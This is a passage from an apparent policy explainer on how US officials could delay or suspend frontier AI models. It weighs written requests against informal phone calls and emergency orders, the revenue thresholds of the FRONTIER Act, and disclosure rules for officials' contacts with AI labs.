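A written request with an expiry date seems the best of the three for a delay this short. It is nearly as fast as a telephone call, and the lab can still refuse if the evidence is poor. If officials want a third or fourth week, they should have to issue an order that the lab can challenge. That would require a new law, since the export power the government used in June was poorly suited to safety.

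### What officials would still settle by telephone

Even with a regulator, officials and labs would discuss most flaws informally, because few flaws would meet the test for an emergency order. Anthropic's draft would probably leave the most to informal discussion, since an official who could not prove a risk to 50 people would have little choice but to ask the lab to act.

Officials would also press smaller companies informally, because the July FRONTIER Act requires outside assessments only from developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An official worried about a smaller lab's model could use the emergency power in an extreme case, but would otherwise have to persuade the company.

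Some decisions are hard to write into a safety law. A rule that identifies dangerous models does not determine which bank, hospital or allied government should get access to a new one first. Even with such a law, the Pentagon would still negotiate its contracts, including any limits on military use.

A new legal power could make officials' phone calls to labs more effective, because a lab would have more reason to accept a request from an official who could suspend its model. If Congress wanted the public to know how officials used the power, it would need disclosure rules as well as a regulator.

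Both disclosure proposals cover only officials' contacts with companies, so neither would record pressure on the regulator. If a White House aide called the commerce secretary to speed up one lab's approval or delay a competitor's, the call would not appear in the log.
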